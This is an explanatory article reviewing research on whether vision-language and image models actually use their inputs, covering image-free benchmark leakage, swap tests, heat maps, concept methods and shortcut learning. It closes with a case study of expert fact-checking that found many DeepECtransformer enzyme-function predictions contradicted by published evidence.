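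Benchmark designers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. But the instruction also asked the model to give a reason, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference. Either way, designers who rely on this check will probably miss some of these questions.

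In B-Clean, their proposed remedy, the tester first gives every candidate model the whole benchmark without images. The tester deletes each question that any model answered correctly, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The tester can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it gets right, but the researchers skipped this step.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
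|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the method would remove about half of a benchmark with no leaks. The remaining questions, which every candidate model got wrong without the image, may also be unusually hard. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

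### Does the model use the picture it is given?

A high score without images shows that the questions leak answers, but not that the model ignores an image when it has one. Suppose a question describes a lifelong smoker who is coughing up blood and asks what the X-ray shows. A doctor might correctly guess lung cancer without the X-ray, but she would change her answer if the X-ray showed something else. A model could do the same. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and their cleaned benchmarks suggest that models often do. GPT-5.1 got every remaining MMMU-Pro question wrong without the images but answered 67.1% of them correctly with the images.

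Testing whether a model ignores its images requires the same question with a different image, preferably one that changes the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a formal definition. A model ignores the image if, for every question q and any two images v and v′, each answer a has the same probability:

p(a | q, v) = p(a | q, v′)

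They also show why ordinary training may not prevent this. The best model that ignores images has a higher training error than the best model that uses them, by H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V). This is how much the image V reduces uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, so training does little to make the model use the image.

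In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on yes-or-no questions about diseases. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

| Model | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer reversed |
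|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

An ideal model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so it ignored the images. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so the changes didn't depend on the disease. The other three models used the images, though far from perfectly. Of these, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64.3% of its correct answers without an image, so a tester who only withheld the images could easily have concluded that it ignored them.

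Lotfinia and colleagues tested a classifier that received only an image. When they replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, the classifier kept 64.2% of its correct answers. It received no written question, so it can't have been relying on the wording of one. It answered "yes" to 84% of the cat pictures, and "yes" was often correct.

Swapping whole X-rays also changes the scanner and perhaps the markers, so a model that relied on those could appear to follow the disease. The researchers therefore blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the disease. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 3.0% for a patch of the same size in a corner. The image-only classifier had followed the swaps best, but covering the marked area changed only 6.3% of its answers. It may have been using cues elsewhere in the image, though in some X-rays other signs of the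 disease remained visible.

A model's accuracy can also fall on the swap test even when it uses the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they attribute to brittle associations between images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its original answers, at most 17% could have been right after the swap, so it must have used many of the new images. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

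Whether a model uses the image can depend on what else it receives. *ModaLens* (2026) reports tests that replaced the image given to the medical model MedGemma-27B with another. The model's answers changed in 20.94% of swaps when it had only the image and the question, but in 4.26% when it also had the radiologist's written report. Most replacement images came from the same patient, so many answers should have stayed the same. The difference still shows that a test without the report would be a poor guide to how the model uses images in a hospital that supplies the report.

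### Looking for mirages inside the model

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) built on the mirage study in *Mirage Probes*. They tested whether the numbers computed inside a model reveal when it is ignoring an image it has received. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead said that it needed the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the internal numbers of two open models.

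To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers paired rewordings that had produced different labels for the same question and image. Across all benchmarks, the basic probes were right 72.2% of the time for one model and 61.2% for the other. A classifier that used only the wording of the answers was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time, so the internal numbers seem to carry some information that the wording does not.

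Probes trained on the difference in the model's internal numbers with and without the image did much better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. But the labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, so these probes may mostly have detected that the model had refused to answer without it.

The labels have the same weakness as the image-free score. An answer counts as "mirage-like" if the model would have given it without the image, even when the model did use the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from the text alone and others from a false internal picture. To test this, researchers would need to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its answers change.

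### Training a model to decline

A model shouldn't describe an image it wasn't given. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer a question when it came with the right image, and to decline when the same question came with a blank image or a wrong one, from either the same field or another. In all 15 versions they trained, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell, from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

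The training also made models refuse some valid images. Four training runs of one model produced refusal rates from 3.5% to 25%, so a hospital would need to measure the rate for the exact version it planned to use.

A "wrong" image, such as another patient's X-ray, may happen to show what the question asks about, in which case the model should answer. Ahmed and colleagues found only 2 likely examples of this among 3,000 training pairs. But when two people judged a sample of the models' responses, they disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same field and on 13 of 140 with a blank image.

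## Heat maps, concepts and other explanations

A tester who swaps a marker or erases a chest drain must already suspect that the model relies on it. Explanation methods could help a radiologist or a lawyer spot cues that nobody had suspected, because they show which parts of an input affected a prediction. Researchers disagree about how often this works.

### What a heat map computes

An attribution map gives each part of the input a number that represents its effect on the prediction. For an image, software usually displays these numbers as colours over the picture, hence the name "heat map".

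The simplest kind uses the gradient, which *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* describes as the derivative of the output with respect to the input image. For pixel i, the value on the map is:

aᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here f(x) is the network's score for image x, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the pixel's value in the heat map is 0.2.

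A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. Suppose a metal marker raises a pneumonia score from 0.30 to 0.99. The score can hardly go higher, so making the marker slightly brighter may barely change it, and the marker could look unimportant on the heat map. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

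Many medical studies use Grad-CAM, which is coarser. It takes the last layer that retains position, finds which patterns in that layer raise the score, and maps where they occur. In ResNet-50, a common network, that layer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A small lung nodule might fill only part of one cell.

A radiologist checking a pneumonia heat map would expect colour on the cloudy part of the lung. Colour on a marker or the edge of the film is a reason to test whether the network relies on that feature. She also needs to know which output the map explains, because a network that scores fourteen diseases can produce fourteen different maps for the same X-ray.

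Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works on any black-box model. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the model's score for each copy. It then looks for the patch weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each patch kept and a 0 for each patch greyed out. The factor π(z) gives more importance to copies closer to the original. LIME allows only a few nonzero weights, so that a person can read the result.

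Suppose a picture has just two patches, snow and an animal. A model's score for "wolf" is 0.9 with both patches, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.1 with only the animal and 0 with neither. An explanation that gives the snow a weight of 0.8 and the animal a weight of 0.1, then adds the weights of the patches present, reproduces all four scores exactly. Now suppose the score is 0.9 whenever at least one patch is present. If all four versions of the picture count equally, the best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.6, which predicts an impossible score of 1.2 for the whole picture.

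Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple weighted sum may fail when the model behaves in a complicated way near the input. Patches can't explain a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tint. Because LIME chooses its copies at random, a second run may give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook such sources of uncertainty.

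### Wolves on snow and horses with a tag

LIME's best-known example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to be bad, though people sometimes retell the example as an accidental discovery. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

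The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but the task was fairly easy, since almost half of the students had suspected snow from the photographs alone.

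The same paper gives a more natural example. A classifier that sorted messages from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94.0% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

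Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with a basic knowledge of religion to choose between the two classifiers by reading explanations, and most chose the better one. Other workers improved the bad classifier by marking words to delete, though they knew nothing about the websites used to test it. They could do this just by knowing the subject, because the words were readable and obviously irrelevant to it.

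Inspecting heat maps one at a time takes too long for a large collection of images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort heat maps into clusters, so that a person could inspect each group. It showed that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's source tag in the corner of the picture. Someone still had to look at the cluster and recognise that the tag had nothing to do with horses.

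### Finding a direction for "ruler"

A ruler can appear anywhere in a skin image, so heat maps of rulers may not form a cluster. A change in colour or brightness has no particular location. Concept methods avoid this problem by using the network's internal activity instead of the pixels.

At each layer, the network turns an image x into a list of numbers, a(x). Researchers collect some images with rulers and some without, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets of lists. The classifier's weights form a direction, h, that stands for "ruler". The projection of any image onto this direction measures how strongly the network registers a ruler in it:

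s(x) = h·a(x)

A high value means only that the network can detect rulers. To find out whether rulers affect its diagnosis, researchers calculate for each image whether a small step along h would raise or lower the melanoma score. The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of images for which the step would raise the melanoma score. A share near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect, while a share near 1 means that the step would nearly always raise it.

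In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used such directions in a four-step procedure to find and correct shortcuts. They tested it on skin images, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrical recordings of the heart.

The first step is to look for unusual behaviour. In a network trained to detect melanoma, clustering the heat maps revealed a black circle that the researchers had added to some melanoma images to imitate the view through a microscope. This method missed rulers, which were scattered across the images. Clustering the network's internal activity revealed both the circle and the rulers. Grouping the network's units by how it used them also revealed rulers, along with hair and a bluish tint. Someone then has to judge whether each of these is a fault. A dermatologist would hesitate to call the tint a fault, because a blue-white haze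 can be a real sign of melanoma.

In the second step, the researchers fit a direction to a few known examples of the cue and rank all the other images by s(x). Annotators check the top-ranked images, correct the labels and fit the direction again. They found rulers and pacemakers this way that earlier annotators had missed.

The third step corrects the network. The most successful method retrained it with a penalty for sensitivity to the cue's direction. The fourth step tests it again. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on clean images and on images where the researchers had added the cue to every class, so that the cue no longer indicated the correct class.

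| Images and added cue | Original network, clean | Original network, cue added | Corrected network, clean | Corrected network, cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, black circle | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Chest, extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

These are large improvements, though all three cues were artificial. Removing the cue's direction without retraining takes less computation, but it lowered accuracy on clean digestive images from 0.97 to 0.83. A cue's direction can overlap with useful medical evidence, and Pahde and colleagues call the resulting loss "collateral damage".

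The explanations gave mixed evidence that the correction had worked. For the black circle, the TCAV score moved to 0.5, which suggests that the network no longer used the cue. But 42% of the heat still fell on the circle, compared with 55% before. The TCAV score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retraining had penalised sensitivity to the same direction that TCAV measures. Accuracy is better evidence, and it still fell by ten percentage points when the circle was present.

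### What a human rights lawyer would ignore

The words in a legal text are easier to judge than a direction in a network. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) used two collections of about 11,000 cases each to study networks that read the facts of a case and predict whether the court found a violation.

In one collection, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases had been rejected by the court as inadmissible on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, but were labelled "no violation". Nearly all of them began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information was in a separate section that the collection left out. A network could therefore predict "no violation" from the word "represented", without using any facts about the alleged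 violation. Paragraph numbers gave a similar clue, because the facts started later in the judgments of admissible cases.

To find more of these words, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict the result, removed the words the trees had used, and repeated the process. One of the researchers, an expert on the court, sorted the removed words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. She also helped identify broader confounders, such as the length of the text and the country accused. This took much less of her time than annotating thousands of cases would have.

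The researchers then trained a second network to predict details such as the country from the first network's internal numbers. They trained the first network to predict the judgment while making the second one fail.

To check the result, the researchers had an expert mark the relevant passages in 50 cases and compared these with the words that integrated gradients highlighted. They also used passages that a lawyer had marked for an earlier study. Santosh and colleagues report that the words highlighted for the adjusted networks consistently matched the experts' passages better than those for networks trained only to predict the outcome.

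Better agreement doesn't mean that the networks could forecast judgments. Court staff write up the facts during the proceedings and don't finalise them until the judges have decided, so the text may already reflect the decision. A network could rely on exactly the passages a lawyer would choose and still benefit from wording influenced by the outcome. Someone who knows how the court drafts its judgments can see this problem, but a list of highlighted words wouldn't show it.

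### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

In the husky experiment, the cue was visible and familiar. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help people who didn't know what to look for. They trained networks on images of hands, knees and dogs, each time adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class as the cue.

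The researchers first checked that the networks had learned the cue. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes, and called the network "spurious" if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then compared the heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

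When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heat maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag (0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method). But for normal networks, which ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog pictures. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the tag.

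If the X-ray had no hospital tag, the map had nothing to highlight. Three of the four methods still gave quite different maps for the spurious and normal networks, with similarities below 0.4. But an engineer usually has no normal network for comparison, and she couldn't tell from a difference between two maps that a hospital tag had caused it. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

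Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who hadn't been warned about possible cues, the median rating for spurious models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 for those who saw concept scores and stayed at 3 for those who saw heat maps or influential training examples.

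Dog breeds are a poor substitute for medical cases, and a radiologist who knows about hospital tags is more like the people who received a warning. The result supports giving explanations to someone who already knows which cues to suspect. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may also reveal unknown cues and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on that task.

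### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often check heat maps by comparing them with the areas a specialist would mark. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when they don't overlap.

The results vary widely. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 images scored an average of 0.72 against radiologists' outlines of the tumours. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* found good agreement overall, but some networks' maps located nodules poorly. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* compared several explanation methods on the same brain tumour network, so the differences between the maps came from the methods.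 Most of the methods gave coarse, noisy maps.

Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, all for correct predictions. In 95, the heat at least partly matched the expected area. Nine of the 100 showed heat on irrelevant artefacts, so those predictions may have depended partly on something other than the disease.

If a heat map doesn't highlight the region an expert would expect, the network may have used a shortcut, or the map may be a bad description of a sound network. A map that does highlight the expected region doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a chest drain can cross the same part of the lung as the disease, and a coarse map can't show which of the two the network used.

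### Patterns across a whole dataset

Recent work tries to make heat maps more reliable by combining thousands of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares three networks. The first is the network being audited, such as one that detects fluid around the lungs. The second learns the same task from data balanced by a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third learns to predict that attribute.

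OSCAR divides every heat map into regions and ranks them by their average heat. It then takes each region's median rank across all the test images, which gives one ranking per network. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex network's more closely than the balanced network can explain. The measure is a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(e₁, e₃)

Here e₁ is what remains of the audited network's ranking after subtracting the part that the balanced network's ranking predicts, and e₃ is the same for the sex network's ranking. Suppose the audited and sex networks' rankings each have a correlation of 0.5 with the balanced network's. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, then ρ is 0, because the balanced network's ranking accounts for all of their resemblance. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, then ρ is about 0.73.

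The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays in which nearly all the patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell as they added more exceptions to this pattern. The cue seemed to be spread across the chest, so a radiologist looking at single heat maps would probably have missed it.

Achara and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could recover a patient's sex from the internal numbers of the biased ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was still 0.909 for the balanced network, which did much better on its worst-performing group, so this check would have been a poor way to tell whether a network relied on the shortcut.

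The researchers also tested the effect of weakening the signal from the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut. In a network that identified blond hair, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For chest X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in another. The maps were therefore much more useful when the cue had a definite location.

OSCAR can find cues that people can't see, but someone must still name the attribute and supply labels for it. Taking the median also hides any cue that appears in a minority of images. If a marker in the top corner matters in 30% of X-rays, the corner's median rank may hardly change. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate map for each image and groups similar ones. It found several distinct patterns within single datasets.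 Some had much higher error rates than others, so an expert could begin with the riskiest group. This method also needs a named attribute.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, come closer to finding cues that nobody has named. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find the parts that affect the prediction. Six audio-language models then describe those parts, and a language model extracts ideas that recur across 30 clips and keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

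The table shows each classifier's average recall, which gives equal weight to the target sound and to all other sounds.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Ideas the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
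| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so the researchers concluded that they had learned shortcuts. The method identified three of these shortcuts. For the bird classifier, it reported only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise the sound as wind. The evidence for that shortcut is also weaker than it appears from the table. A classifier trained on birds without wind scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others, so the windy clips were probably easier anyway.

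The descriptions contained mistakes too. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method produced the descriptions "explosion" and "beep". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio-language models mislabeled dense clapping as an explosion and abruptly cut music as a beep. An expert who read only these descriptions might have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested how well several methods correct shortcuts when data is scarce and the shortcut is very strong. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data, was the most consistent. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

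Most of the methods they tested require information about which training images contain the cue. The researchers tried to get this from SpRAy, the clustering method that had found the horse tag, but it worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images were exceptions to the pattern. Strong shortcuts leave the fewest exceptions, though they are the most important to find. The shortage also made it hard to choose the best corrected network, because the validation data contained too few exceptions to measure improvement.

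### Where, what and why

A heat map can support a claim about which parts of an image the score was sensitive to. Even that claim needs a control, because Adebayo and colleagues found heat on tags that their networks ignored. A tester could check whether the map changes when the network's behaviour does, for example by making the same map for a network known not to use the tag.

Knowing where a network responded is not enough to establish what it used. Pahde and colleagues found that their networks responded to the edge of the black circle, not the whole circle, a distinction that the word "circle" would have hidden. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the cue could be a tumour, a drain or the texture left by a scanner. Changing these one at a time, as in the tests on altered X-rays, can show which one affects the score. An explanation such as a heat map is still useful because it leaves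 fewer features to test.

No explanation of a network can show why its answer was right, because that depends on facts outside the network. Doctors could read the additive model of pneumonia risk in full, but they still had to use their own knowledge to explain why asthmatic patients had survived.

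## Checking predictions against the published record

In many fields, specialists have published much of the knowledge needed to judge a prediction, so a checker can look it up. This is especially useful when a model makes predictions about unlabeled cases, since its developers can't calculate a test score for those.

In 2023, researchers used a neural network to predict the functions of several hundred poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and all three seemed to be right. Other specialists then compared the predictions with the published evidence and judged more than half of them wrong.

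### Enzyme numbers

Enzymes are proteins (chains of amino acids) that speed up particular chemical reactions. Biologists classify these reactions with four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which run from general to specific. Malate dehydrogenase, for example, is 1.1.1.37. The first 1 means that the enzyme carries out an oxidation or reduction, the next two parts narrow down the chemistry, and the 37 identifies the exact reaction, which involves a molecule called malate. Lactate dehydrogenase does the same kind of chemistry on a different molecule, so its number is 1.1.1.27.

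*E. coli* is one of the most studied organisms in biology, but about 1,600 of its genes still lack good experimental evidence of what they do. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, presented DeepECtransformer, which predicts EC numbers from a protein's amino acid sequence. Its neural network scores each of 2,802 EC numbers and assigns any number whose score passes a threshold. If none does, a second program looks for a known enzyme with a similar sequence and copies its EC number.

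The researchers collected 22 million enzyme sequences from UniProt, a public protein database, and randomly set aside a tenth of them for testing. On the test enzymes used to compare methods, 97% of the numbers DeepECtransformer predicted were right, and it found 95% of the correct numbers. A standard search for similar sequences was right slightly more often (98%) but found only 59% of the correct numbers.

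DeepECtransformer predicted EC numbers for 464 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins. Kim and colleagues purified three of them, YgfF, YjdM and YciO, and detected the predicted reaction in each.

### Grading 453 predictions by hand

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied YciO more than a decade earlier. According to Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, she knew from that work that the prediction for YciO was wrong, so she and her colleagues checked the other predictions.

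In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues examined 453 of the predictions one at a time, using protein databases and a search tool that finds papers about a protein or its relatives. They counted a prediction as contradicted if published evidence pointed to a different function, if *E. coli* doesn't carry out the reaction at all, or if another protein does the job and experiments had shown that it has no backup. They also rejected many predictions because the network had given the same number to unrelated proteins.

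| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted | 245 | 54% |

Of the predictions, 166 were correct, but only three of those added anything to the database. Some of the 42 uncertain predictions may also be correct.

The evidence against the 245 predictions varies in strength. The reviewers found published evidence against 119 of them. The other 126 were repeated labels, which the reviewers judged mainly by whether the protein belonged to a suitable family. Counting only the 119 would still give an error rate of 26%. The reviewers also knew what the network had predicted, and they don't mention a second person grading independently in their methods section, so some borderline grades might change.

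The published record can also be wrong. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that experiments support the functions of at most 15% of the proteins in UniProt, and perhaps fewer than 0.5%. Software has inferred most of the other functions from similar sequences. Kim and colleagues found an algal protein that UniProt listed as a lactate dehydrogenase but their network identified as a malate dehydrogenase, and their laboratory tests showed that the network was right. A checker who treated every disagreement with UniProt as an error would have marked this prediction wrong, so it's important to look for the experiment behind a database entry.

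### Three contradicted predictions

The network predicted that the *E. coli* protein YjhQ was a mycothiol synthase, an enzyme that helps make the molecule mycothiol. UniProt already listed YjhQ as an uncharacterised enzyme of the same general type, and the first three parts of its EC number matched the prediction. But *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol, and its genome lacks the other enzymes needed to do so, which means a mycothiol synthase would have no substrate there. A biologist can therefore reject the prediction without knowing what YjhQ does.

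The network predicted that YrhB has a function that another *E. coli* protein, QueD, already performs. Cells sometimes have two enzymes for the same job, so this alone doesn't refute the prediction. However, other researchers had found that *E. coli* with a defective *queD* gene lacked the activity. If YrhB did the same job, some activity should have remained, unless the cells weren't making YrhB under those conditions.

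The YciO error is the most instructive because the laboratory test had seemed to confirm the prediction. The network gave YciO the same EC number as TsaC, an enzyme that performs the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNA, which cells use to build proteins. YciO and TsaC are probably paralogs, proteins descended from two copies of one ancestral gene. After a gene duplicates, one copy can take on a new function while keeping much of the original sequence. YciO still has most of TsaC's active site, the part of an enzyme where the reaction happens.

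YciO can carry out TsaC's reaction, but extremely slowly. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO's rate in the 2023 test with an earlier measurement of TsaC's rate at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. YciO produced 0.14 nanomoles per litre per minute, and TsaC produced 2.8 micromoles, which is 20,000 times as much.

Experiments in living cells had already shown that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job. *Conservation and Diversification of tRNA t6A-Modifying Enzymes* (Su, Jin and Zhang, 2022) reports that *E. coli* dies without the gene for TsaC, although the equivalent gene from yeast or another bacterium can rescue it. Thomas adds that *E. coli* needs TsaC even when it makes extra YciO. Twelve years before the network's prediction appeared, *Synergistic use of plant-prokaryote comparative genomics for functional annotations* (Gerdes and colleagues, 2011) described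 an experiment on yeast that lacked its own version of TsaC and therefore lacked the RNA modification. Adding the *E. coli* gene for TsaC restored the modification, but adding the gene for YciO did not.

Nobody yet knows what YciO does. It has a large, positively charged patch on its surface that TsaC lacks, and in many species its gene lies near one that helps process ribosomal RNA, another part of the cell's protein-building machinery. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think YciO may have a role there.

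### A reaction in a tube and a job in a cell

A laboratory test can detect a reaction that hardly matters to the cell. Researchers purify the protein and give it plenty of starting material, so even a weak side reaction may show up. In the cell, the protein might be scarce or never come into contact with that material, and another enzyme might catalyze the same reaction thousands of times faster. Enzymes often keep a trace of an ancestor's activity, which is a likely explanation for YciO's activity.

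Kim and colleagues compared YciO with an enzyme from *Bacillus subtilis* rather than with TsaC from *E. coli*. YciO's activity per milligram of protein was at least six times the published figures for the *B. subtilis* enzyme. The two research teams used different units, so their comparisons can't be combined directly, but YciO looked like a good enzyme or a very poor one depending on what it was compared with.

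An EC number describes a reaction, and Kim and colleagues wrote that they had validated "enzymatic activities", so all three tests succeeded in that narrow sense. They also wrote that researchers must confirm predicted functions by experiment, and proposed their predictions as candidates for further review.

But they also presented the three tests as evidence that the network could discover unknown functions, and recommended it for building models of a cell's whole metabolism. One of them, Sang Yup Lee, said in Analytik News that the network "quickly and accurately predicts enzyme functions". A metabolic model must specify which protein does which job in the cell. If it listed YciO as a second TsaC, it would wrongly predict that *E. coli* could survive without TsaC.

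De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues were less critical of the predictions for the other two proteins. They graded the one for YjdM as uncertain. YjdM was more than twice as active in the test as a known enzyme from another species, but earlier experiments had suggested that *E. coli* lacks this activity. Bacteria also often keep genes for related reactions side by side, and in most species the gene for YjdM isn't near the expected genes. They accepted the prediction for YgfF, which agreed with an existing classification of its protein family. They don't describe any test of YgfF in living cells, so they seem to have held it to a lower standard than YciO.

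The original team seems not to have published a reply or correction. Two of its members helped write a later survey, *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025). It repeats DeepECtransformer's test scores without discussing the criticism, although the 2024 preprint of the hand review was already public. The survey acknowledges that scarce data makes the last part of an EC number hard to predict. It also notes that networks trained in the usual way can only assign labels from their training data, so they can't predict a function that nobody has catalogued.

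### Repeated labels

The network labelled 12 of the 453 proteins as histidine kinases, a common kind of enzyme that helps bacteria respond to their surroundings. None of the 12 had a sequence resembling any histidine kinase family, and experiments had already shown that eight did something else (one helps to transport iron). The network also gave 15 proteins the number for a particular sugar-transport system. Four belonged to that system, but the other 11 came from unrelated families of transporters.

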